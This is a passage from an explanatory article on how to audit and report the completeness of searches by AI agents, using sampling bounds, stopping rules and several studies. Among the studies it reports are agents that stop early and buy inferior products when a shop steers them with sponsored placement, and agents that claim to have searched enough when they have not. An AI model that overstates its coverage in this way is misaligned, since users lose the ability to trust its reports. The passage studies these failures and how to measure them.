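Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that it can't avoid much of it. Suppose an audit has to rule out *m* or more misses in an excluded pool of *N*₀ documents. If there are that many, it may wrongly rule them out with a probability of at most δ. If there are none, it must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − β. When nothing is missing, the average number of excluded documents it judges is then at least

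(1 − β − δ) × *N*₀/*m*.

This holds even if the auditor judges every document the agent passed and chooses each excluded document in light of the earlier judgments. The proof compares two collections:

1. In the first, the agent has missed nothing. The audit judges *T* excluded documents and certifies the search with a probability of at least 1 − β.
2. The second is identical except that *m* excluded documents, chosen at random, are relevant. The chance that any of them is among the *T* judged documents is at most *mT*/*N*₀.
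3. If none is, the auditor sees exactly what they saw in the first collection, and so certifies the search wrongly.
4. The chance of wrongly certifying is therefore at least 1 − β − *mT*/*N*₀, using the average value of *T*. This can't exceed δ, which gives the bound.

In the table's 75% row, *N*₀ is 9,800 and *m* is 51. With β and δ both at 5%, any valid audit needs at least 173 judgments on average. The simple random sample needs about 560, so the best possible audit would cut the work to about a third.

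An agent may have a good idea of where its missed documents are, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stratified audit that can use that knowledge. The auditor divides the excluded pool into groups, samples the promising ones more heavily, and adds up a separate bound for each. But the unpromising groups still need a bound. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 excluded documents look like near misses, and the auditor reads them all and finds 10 relevant ones. If 300 documents sampled from the other 9,000 contain none, up to 89 relevant ones could remain there. Counting the 10 as found, the certified figure is only 160/249, or 64%, because reading the near misses did little to rule out relevant documents elsewhere.

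### Sampling on both sides

The auditor in the first example knew that exactly 150 of the passed documents were relevant. When an agent passes too many documents for anyone to read, the auditor can sample those too. Let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the shares of the collection that the agent passed and excluded. If *L* is a lower bound on the relevant share of the passed documents and *U* is an upper bound on the relevant share of the excluded ones, then

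completeness ratio ≥ *p*₁*L* / (*p*₁*L* + *p*₀*U*).

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the result holds with at least 95% confidence.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a hypothetical example in which a filter passes 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor judges 300 of the 70,000 excluded sentences and finds none relevant, which gives an upper bound of 853 relevant sentences among those excluded. The auditor also judges 500 of the passed sentences and finds 100 relevant, which gives an estimate of about 6,000 relevant sentences among those passed and a lower bound of 4,983. The certified completeness ratio is therefore 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or 85.3%.

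The sample of 300 excluded items is the same size as in the first example, where the certified ratio was only 60%. The ratio is higher here because relevant sentences are common, so even the upper bound of 853 misses is small compared with the number found. The result is still fragile, because one relevant sentence in the excluded sample would raise the bound to 1,287 and lower the certified ratio to 79%, and two would lower it to 75%.

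Chang and Zhang calculate the sample size needed to estimate the missed share to within a chosen margin. In their hypothetical conference, three AI reviewers passed 200 of 1,000 submissions. Estimating the missed share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires auditing 473 submissions under Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound, but only 192 under an exact hypergeometric calculation. Neither number grows if the conference adds more AI reviewers.

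Five points is a wide margin, however. Human experts accepted 120 of the 200 submissions. If the audit estimated that the reviewers had missed another 150, the true number could be from 100 to 200, which puts completeness between 38% and 55%. In the collection of 10,000 documents, the same margin would be 500 documents either way, far more than the 150 the agent found.

An audit can also find some of the missed items it is meant to count. If the reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable submissions, as their overlap suggested, the 192 audited submissions should include at least 36 of them. A fourth reviewer of the same kind could find at most 30, but would probably take less of the experts' time.

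### Fix the search before judging the sample

All of these bounds hold only if the search is final before anyone uses the audit judgments. Suppose the auditor finds two relevant documents among the 300, and the agent adds search terms that retrieve both. The remaining sampled documents are all irrelevant, so a careless auditor could report the 1% bound. But the new terms may retrieve none of the dozens of other missed documents that those two represented.

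Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow the agent to learn from a failed audit, but the revised search needs a fresh sample, because even knowing only that the last search failed could shape the next one. The choice of the next document to audit may depend on earlier judgments only if it follows a preset rule with a known error rate.

They also show how to choose among several versions of a search if the versions are fixed beforehand. In their example, three successively broader versions pass 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection, and the user wants a missed share of at most 1%. The auditor judges 300 excluded documents for each version and finds none relevant. Splitting the 5% error allowance three ways gives upper bounds of 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84%, so the user would choose the second version.

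If the target is also fixed in advance, the auditor doesn't have to split the allowance. They can test the broadest version first, then the next broadest, and stop at the first failure. A narrower version misses everything a broader one misses and possibly more, so the auditor can accept a bad version only if the first bad one tested passes. That single test has a 5% chance of error. With the same samples, the bound for the narrowest version becomes 0.84%, and the user could choose it and read half as many documents.

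### Practice in law and medicine

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) traces completeness targets with statistical guarantees to litigation, where one side may have to find relevant documents and hand them to the other. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares ways of calculating a range for the completeness ratio from samples. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite its finding that the range from the usual bell-curve approximation often fails to contain the true ratio. The first example shows one way this can happen. With no relevant documents among 300, the textbook margin of error is √(0 × 1/300), or zero, so the approximation would put the search at 100% complete with no uncertainty.

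In much of this work, a program ranks the documents, people judge the highest-ranked ones, and the program learns from their judgments and ranks the rest again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) presents valid sampling rules for stopping such a review. It also shows that going past the completeness target, which researchers had treated as harmless in earlier evaluations, is a major source of extra work. Using a larger sample almost always reduced the total work, including the sampling itself.

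In the collection of 10,000 documents, a small sample can create more work than it saves. Suppose the agent has missed 17 relevant documents, so its true completeness is 90%, and the user wants to certify at least 75%. A sample of 560 must contain no relevant documents, which would happen only 37% of the time. The other 63% of the time, the user would have to keep searching even though the search had already passed the target. A sample of 2,000 can certify 75% with up to five relevant documents in it, so the same search would pass 89% of the time.

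Medical and environmental reviewers have the same problem when they screen thousands of abstracts. One common method is to take a random sample at the start. In an example from *When to stop reviewing* (2026), reviewers find 5 relevant studies in a sample of 100, infer that a collection of 10,000 has about 500, and stop once they have found that many. The 95% confidence interval for that total is roughly 160 to 1,130.

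Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how often this method fails even with a much larger sample. Their example has 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, a first sample of 1,000, and a reviewer who stops after finding 95% of the estimated total. In 48% of cases, the estimate is too low, so the reviewer stops too early. In another 29%, it is so high that the reviewer reads the entire collection. In the remaining 23%, the method saves work and reaches the target.

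Their alternative is to take the sample at the end:

1. The reviewer screens the ranked documents until the search seems nearly complete, then starts drawing at random from those that remain.
2. After each draw, a program calculates the smallest number of relevant documents that must have remained when sampling began if completeness is still below the target.
3. It then calculates the probability of finding as few relevant documents as the reviewer has found, if that many remained.
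4. The reviewer stops when this probability falls below 5%.

In the running example with a 95% target, the number in step 2 is 8. If the reviewer finds nothing relevant, they can stop after about 3,060 draws, as in the table above. If they find one relevant document, it counts as found, but they need about 4,200 draws in total.

In tests on past reviews, the method saved an average of 17% of the screening work. According to *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), it missed the 95% target in 0.59% of runs, well below the permitted 5%. The rate was probably this low because many reviews had already passed the target when sampling began, which also helps explain why the savings are small.

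Later results suggest that this trade-off is hard to avoid. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (2026) tested 15 stopping methods on 81 real datasets. Only one reliably reached its target, and it stopped later than necessary. Many published reviews don't give readers enough information to judge the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 reviews that excluded records automatically, and 57 of them did not say when or why they had stopped screening.

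### When a language model does the screening

An audit works the same way whether a person, a keyword list or a language model left the documents out. *ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which a search component picks candidate sentences and a language model decides which to keep. The system linked related sentences in two news articles, or in a peer review and the paper under review. People had judged only the system's suggestions, so Basch and colleagues had annotators find every link in about a tenth of the data. The system had found 77% of the links in the news articles and 59% in the reviews.

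A language model could also judge the audit sample, reading thousands of excluded documents cheaply, but it may miss some relevant ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to correct for these misses. If the model has a probability of at least *s* of identifying each relevant document, the auditor divides the upper bound on misses by *s*. In the first example, a model with *s* = 0.8 would raise the bound from about 97 to 122 and lower the certified completeness to 55%.

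The difficulty is that *s* has to apply to the documents that the agent missed, which may be exactly the ones a similar model finds hard. The gaze review described earlier, in which people and models screened the same records, provides a measure of this. GPT-5.4 rejected 55 of the 316 papers known to be eligible. The counts from that study show how many of those 55 each of the other screeners would have caught:

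| Second judge | Share of all eligible papers kept | Share of GPT-5.4's misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, second run | 83% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 62% |
| Four assistants | 82% | 64% |
| Lead reviewer | 83% | 84% |

An auditor who used GPT-5.4 to check its own exclusions and assumed that it recognises 83% of relevant papers would certify far too high a level of completeness. In the first example, the auditor would certify 56% completeness with *s* = 0.83, but only about 30% with *s* = 0.27. Gemini 3 kept fewer eligible papers overall but would be a much better judge of what GPT-5.4 missed. The lead reviewer's figure may be too high because the lead reviewer also decided which papers were eligible.

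A judge that wrongly marks excluded documents as relevant makes the agent appear to have missed more than it did. If a model does this for 2% of excluded documents, it will flag about 6 of the 300, which scales up to 196 misses that don't exist. This error can only make the bound on misses too cautious, and a person can remove most of it by checking the six flagged documents. False positives are more dangerous in the sample of passed documents, where they inflate the number found and can make the certified completeness too high.

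Human judgments aren't a perfect standard either. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* (2025) notes that manual screening probably contains errors because screeners get tired and tend to include too many records.

### The open web has no list to draw from

An auditor needs a list to draw a random sample. No complete list of web pages exists, and a search engine can't substitute for one, because it returns the pages that best match a query. Sampling the results of random queries would favour pages that match many queries and rank highly, and an agent is also more likely to have found those pages.

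A complete list would not solve the problem. Suppose it had a billion pages and the agent had found 40 relevant ones. By the lower bound, even the best possible audit would need about 82 million judgments to certify 80% completeness. An auditor therefore has to shrink the pool, and each way of doing so leaves out pages that might be relevant.

One option is to audit a *bounded collection*, such as every record that a very broad query returns from a research database. If that query returns 2,000 records and the agent found 40 relevant ones among them, certifying 80% completeness takes about 470 judgments, compared with 238,000 for an index of a million. But the result doesn't cover papers outside the 2,000. Even a large database has gaps, as the marine researchers found with Web of Science. If a database holds 90% of the relevant papers and the agent has found 80% of those, it has found 72%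 overall. A broader query leaves out fewer relevant papers but requires more judgments.

The easiest bounded collection to assemble is the set of results that the agent's own queries returned and the agent rejected, which software can log automatically. Auditing these results can show that the agent is too strict, but not that it missed a subject it never searched for.

A tester can also read everything in a small part of the material the agent was asked to search, as Basch and colleagues did. For a literature search, that might mean every paper from one conference in one year. If 10 of them are relevant and the agent found 6, it found 60% of that conference's relevant papers. That figure applies to the whole search only if the agent does equally well elsewhere, and papers from a well-known conference are probably easier to find than papers from an obscure journal. Basch and colleagues' figures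 have a similar weakness, because a tenth of their data is only about two pairs of documents for each kind of text, and one unusual pair could change the result considerably.

The third substitute is to hold back some items that the tester already knows are relevant and see whether the agent finds them. If these items are a random sample of all the relevant ones, the result gives a valid lower bound on the agent's completeness. An agent that has found a share *c* of all the relevant items would find all *k* held-back items with a probability of about *c*ᵏ. If it finds 14 out of 14, its completeness is at least 80% with 95% confidence. Finding 59 out of 59 would raise that lower bound to 95%.

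Reviewers of bounded collections already use this idea as a stopping rule. They sample at random until they have a set number of relevant documents, then screen the collection in ranked order until they have reached all the relevant documents from the sample. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tested this rule on medical reviews. With five known documents, the rule found 99.9% of the relevant documents on average, but it required reading two-thirds of the collection.

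Finding those known items can take as much work as an audit. If 1.5% of a collection is relevant, it takes about 930 random judgments to find 14 relevant documents. Nobody can draw documents at random from the open web, so there the tester has to use surveys or experts, which are biased towards prominent papers. The tester can't use papers that the agent found, because the agent would score 100% on them.

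In a bounded collection, a tester can make known items harder to find by rewriting them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test that takes a random sample of relevant items, generates variants of each with different wording or spelling, and counts the items with at least one variant that the filter excludes. For example, a tester could replace "accident" with "unfortunate situation" and check whether the agent's queries still retrieve the document. If the filter excludes no variant of any of 300 sampled items, the true share of relevant items with an excluded variant is at most about 1.2%, with 97.5% confidence. This bound applies only to the kinds of rewriting that the tester included.

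## Deciding when to stop and what to tell the user

An audit measures what a finished search missed, but the agent first has to decide that the search is finished. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) tested that decision in nine simulated online shops. In each task, an agent must buy the one product that meets certain requirements and is best on certain preferences, such as the lightest laptop under $1,000. The agent does every task in two versions of the shop, with identical catalogues and prices. One version is neutral, while the other promotes a random set of wrong products using methods common in real shops, such as sponsored slots, favourable ranking and low-stock warnings.

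Agents from five model families bought the right product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of steered ones. On five harder tasks, each with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort chose correctly in 90% of neutral runs and in none of 50 steered runs. In all 50, it stopped on the first page of 24 products, about 1% of the catalogue, and bought one that met the requirements but was not the best.

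Li and colleagues also read through 200 runs from the main test. Agents often said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. This reading was exploratory and did not measure how often this happened, but it suggests that users can learn little from such statements about how much the agent has covered.

Stopping early explains only part of what went wrong. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48, so its position affected how they valued it as well as whether they looked at it.

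### Answering too soon and searching too long

Shao and colleagues used SeekBench to measure how often question-answering agents stop too soon. In their main table, agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before reaching good evidence in 35.3% of traces, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model. Their appendix gives 76.5% for the same trained agents. The lower figure is safer to quote because the four agents' separate rates range from 22.6% to 46.1%. The higher one may count only traces that end in an answer, though Shao and colleagues do not say so.

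Search-R1, the most cautious of these agents, had the opposite problem and failed to answer in 18.7% of traces even though it had found good evidence. Another agent retrieved a passage stating that Jack Dee had won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*, but kept searching for the winner before naming him.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied this second failure by deliberately breaking the search tool. They gave seven agents questions that require facts from two passages, and allowed eight actions for each question. When the tool failed, it returned an unrelated passage. Every model whose judgments they recorded called 97% to 100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the time, and otherwise usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that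 point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the experimenters forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

An agent that stops after eight steps whatever happens can look as if it is responding to the evidence, because useless results pile up as time passes. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared searches at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful).

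An agent that stops by the clock scores zero. One that stops because useless results have accumulated scores above zero. They then tried giving the agents various kinds of help:

| Help given | Δ, Qwen3-8B | Δ, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| That permission, the budget and a step counter | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| A stopping rule in words | −0.18 | +0.08 |
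| The budget and a price for each search | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.15 | Not tested |
| A stopping rule enforced by software | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A negative score does not always indicate a mistake, because an agent that has seen something useful has a better reason to answer. But in a second analysis that separated the effects of useful and useless results, each additional useless result barely changed the smaller agents' chance of answering.

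Under the enforced rule, once an agent has called five results in a row useless, the software removes every action except answering. This guarantees a positive score, so the change in accuracy is more informative. Accuracy rose for all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points on average across six patterns of failure. Telling agents their budget raised some models' accuracy just as much, but the smaller agents waited until the deadline to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions, these agents moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and gained nothing.

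Stronger models may do better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, though it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. The failures were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five for sources that recover quickly or not at all. In a search for everything on a topic, answering from memory would make little sense, so five useless results would be a reason to change the query or the source, and possibly to report a gap.

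An agent can also keep searching when it already has what it needs. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave two agents the decisive passage at the start and let them search freely. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron searched until its limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer, even when asked for one with no search tools available. When given the same passages but no search tool, it answered correctly 89% of the time. Qwen3.5 reached its limit without a usable answer only once when it had the passage and could also search. The sample was small, with 26 questions for Nemotron and 25 for Qwen3.5, but it shows that the problem depends on the model.

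An accurate completeness estimate would not have helped most of these agents, because they did not act on the accurate judgments they already had. An agent has to use the estimate to decide when to stop. A tester could check whether it does by adapting Δ to compare, at the same step, how often the agent stops when its estimate is above the user's target and how often it stops when the estimate is below. If the two rates are equal, the estimate is not affecting the agent's decision to stop.

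### Making a separate check approve the end

Li and colleagues gave their shopping agent a tool for checking its decision before it bought anything. To pass, the agent has to account for all the options and quote either the total number of options the shop displays or a page bar that lists every page up to the last. The agent also writes down the user's requirements at the start and keeps them fixed. Li and colleagues describe the tool as optional, although the agent is instructed to use it.

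With both the tool and the written requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in 80% of 15 runs in the steered shops with 2,112 products, up from zero. The tool alone gave 66.7%, and the written requirements alone gave 6.7%. Detailed advice to search widely and verify the choice, without the tool, lengthened the runs almost as much but gave only 13.3%. The extra searching therefore mattered less than the requirement to show that the search was finished.

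This check works because a shop displays how many products it has. A user who wants every paper on a topic has no such number, except within a bounded collection.

*HARNESS-SEARCH* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping check that does not require knowing the total amount of relevant information. One component searches, another decides which documents to keep, and a third, the auditor, must approve stopping. The auditor tries to write an answer from the documents kept so far, then checks whether the necessary information is there, whether the documents support the answer, and whether they fit together. If it does not approve, it identifies what is missing and the search must change direction.

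On questions with a known set of evidence documents, the full system kept 57.8% of them. Without the auditor it kept 52.1%, a difference of 5.7 points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.9). Removing the component that manages the kept documents had a larger effect, lowering the share by 13.1 points. A single agent told to play all three roles came within 2.5 points of the full system, so separating the roles helped only a little.

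The auditor's rejections were a poor indicator of missing documents. In 1,277 of 2,944 rejections, the search had already retrieved every document that directly supported the answer. Some of those rejections may still have been justified, because the auditor sees only the documents the system kept. In the other 1,667, at least one such document was missing, but further searching found a new one only 347 times, or about one in five.

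Wang and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that the evidence is enough for an answer. The final sets still lacked 42% of the evidence documents on average, so this auditor's approval cannot replace an estimate of how much was missed. In *Don't Stop Early*, Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns a business request into an outline and keeps collecting evidence until each part meets a set standard. They report less premature stopping and deeper, more consistent reports. But an outline can only prompt a search for the subjects it lists, so meeting its standard cannot replace that estimate either.

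A completeness check would replace the auditor with a numerical estimate of how much of the relevant information the agent has found, and software rather than the agent would enforce the calibrated stopping rule. With SeekerGym's error margins, though, nearly every search would continue until its budget ran out.

### Enough of the literature, or enough to decide

A user can tell the agent to stop when more evidence would not change a decision, instead of setting a completeness target. Fletcher and Stevenson tried this on reviews of medical tests. They assumed someone wants to know whether a test detects more than 75% of ill people (its sensitivity) or wrongly flags fewer than 10% of healthy people (its false positive rate).

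A program ranks the documents, and each relevant study updates a pooled estimate, *p̂*. If θ is the threshold, reading stops when

|*p̂* − θ| > margin of error,

using the 95% margin. Suppose the pooled sensitivity is 85%. With a margin of 12 points it could be as low as 73%, so the reviewer reads on. With a margin of 8 points it is at least 77%, so the reviewer stops.

They compared this rule with others on 135 sets of results, counting how often each reached the decision that all the evidence would support:

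| Question | Stopping rule | Relevant studies found | Screening saved | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 70% completeness | 75% | 90% | 96.3% |
| False positive rate | Diminishing returns | 91% | 75% | 99.3% |
| False positive rate | Settled decision | 31% | 85% | 97.0% |
| Sensitivity | 70% completeness | 75% | 90% | 88.9% |
| Sensitivity | Diminishing returns | 91% | 75% | 98.1% |
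| Sensitivity | Settled decision | 42% | 74% | 92.6% |

The settled-decision rule usually reached the same decision as the full evidence with well under half of the relevant studies, so a search can be very incomplete and still sufficient. Its advantage over the alternatives is less clear. The 70% rule requires knowing the total number of relevant studies in advance, so nobody could use it in practice. But the diminishing-returns rule, which stops when new relevant studies become much rarer than they were at first, doesn't require the total. On the sensitivity question, it saved as much work as the settled-decision rule and agreed with the full evidence more often.

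The settled-decision rule saved much less reading when the decision was close. It required reading the whole collection for 10% of the false-positive questions and 22% of the sensitivity questions. That can be the right response, because sometimes even the full evidence leaves the answer in doubt, which a completeness target cannot show. If the correct behavior is to stop when the full evidence is conclusive and continue when it is not, the rule was right in 80% to 82% of cases, and no other rule exceeded 73%.

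The rule can fail because it assumes that the unread studies resemble the ones already read. If the ranking puts favourable studies first, the margin of error can shrink around the wrong value. An agent following the rule would leave the contradictory forty-first paper unread. The rule also has the optional-stopping problem, because it recalculates the margin after every study.

In their other paper, Fletcher and Stevenson weigh the cost of reading against the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose a company is deciding whether to apply for a patent. One earlier document that describes the invention, known as prior art, is enough to defeat the application. Let *b* be the probability that such a document exists, and suppose that either wrong decision costs £10,000 more than the right one. Learning the truth is then worth min(*b*, 1 − *b*) × £10,000. If ρ is the chance that the next document is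 prior art and *c* is the cost of reading it, the company continues as long as

ρ × (value of learning the truth) > *c*.

Suppose the company started with *b* at 50% and has found nothing, and that a search like this one would miss existing prior art one time in nine. By Bayes' rule, *b* falls to 10%, and learning the truth is worth £1,000. If prior art exists, the next document has a 1% chance of being it, so ρ is 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. Under the rule, reading the next document is worth £1, so the company stops if reading it costs £5.

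That is too early by the company's figures. The document has a 0.1% chance of preventing a £10,000 mistake, so reading it is worth £10. The rule puts its value at £1 because it counts the 10% probability twice, once in ρ and once in the value of learning the truth. Fletcher and Stevenson report that, under the prices they chose, their rules generally balanced benefits and costs better than completeness targets did. The approach may therefore be sound, but a user should calculate the value of the next document directly.

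The "one time in nine" is a judgment about the search's coverage. If the prior art would be in a language the search didn't cover, an empty result is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist, and *b* should stay near 50%. To use a decision-based rule, an agent therefore still needs a good idea of what an empty search could have missed.

Decision-based stopping works best when one user has one specific question and can say what would settle it. Once the patent searcher finds prior art, they don't need to read the remaining documents. More complete retrieval may not improve the answer either. When Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20, agents retrieved 8.6 percentage points more of the documents containing the answer, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6.

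A completeness target makes more sense when the person searching is not the person who will use the results. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over documents that help its opponent, so the opponent has little reason to trust that side's view that further documents would change nothing. An outsider can also check whether a completeness target was met without knowing how anyone will use the documents. The same reasoning applies to a survey for many readers with different questions, and to any claim that no study has found something.

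### A report that a user can act on

Suppose a user has asked for papers on the side effects of a drug, and a reviewer has audited the agent's search. The agent could write:

> The agent searched one medical database for papers in English up to September 2026. A broad query returned 2,000 records, of which 40 are relevant. A reviewer then read a random sample of 470 of the other 1,960 records and found no more relevant papers. With 95% confidence, the agent missed no more than 10 relevant papers in the 2,000 records, which means it found at least 80% of them. This estimate assumes that the reviewer recognised every relevant paper in the sample. It does not cover papers outside the 2,000 records, such as those that are missing from the database, are in other languages, or use a name for the drug that was not in the query. A brief search of a second database found three relevant papers that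 the first one lacks. There may be more, and the agent cannot estimate how many. The agent stopped because it had reached the 80% target. The 40 papers are enough to show which side effects studies have reported, but not to show that any other side effect has never been reported.

The phrase "in those 2,000 records" is the most important part, because without it a reader would read 80% as a share of everything ever written. The number of missing papers makes the percentage concrete. The report also gives the reason for stopping, since an agent that ran out of searches can produce the same 40 papers as one that reached its target.

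Without an audit, the agent could tell the user much less, because even the best calibrated ranges from SeekerGym were too wide to guide a user. It would be better for the agent to say that it does not know whether it has found most of the papers than to give a lone figure such as "60%".

None of the studies discussed here tested how people respond to a completeness statement. The fault-tree experiments come closest. Students in them underestimated the missing causes despite a warning that the list was probably incomplete. A general disclaimer such as "this list may not be exhaustive" may therefore have little effect. Naming the kinds of paper that are missing should work better, if people give more weight to possibilities that are spelled out.

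There is some evidence on how language models respond to confident wording, which matters when one agent passes its findings to another. Pagadala and colleagues put a wrong answer into a conversation and then supplied passages that contained the right one. Nemotron, one of the four models tested, repeated the wrong answer 7.5% of the time when the earlier statement was hedged and 27.5% of the time when it was confident. The other three repeated the confident version no more than 3% of the time. An overconfident summary can therefore lead at least one model to repeat a wrong answer despite the evidence against it.

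Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving readers the same 40 papers with either no statement, a general disclaimer, an estimated range for the number of missing papers, or that range plus a list of what the search could not reach. Readers would then choose whether to keep searching. A useful statement would make them search more when many papers are missing and stop when few are. A statement that made them search more in both cases would have made them more cautious without helping them decide when to stop.
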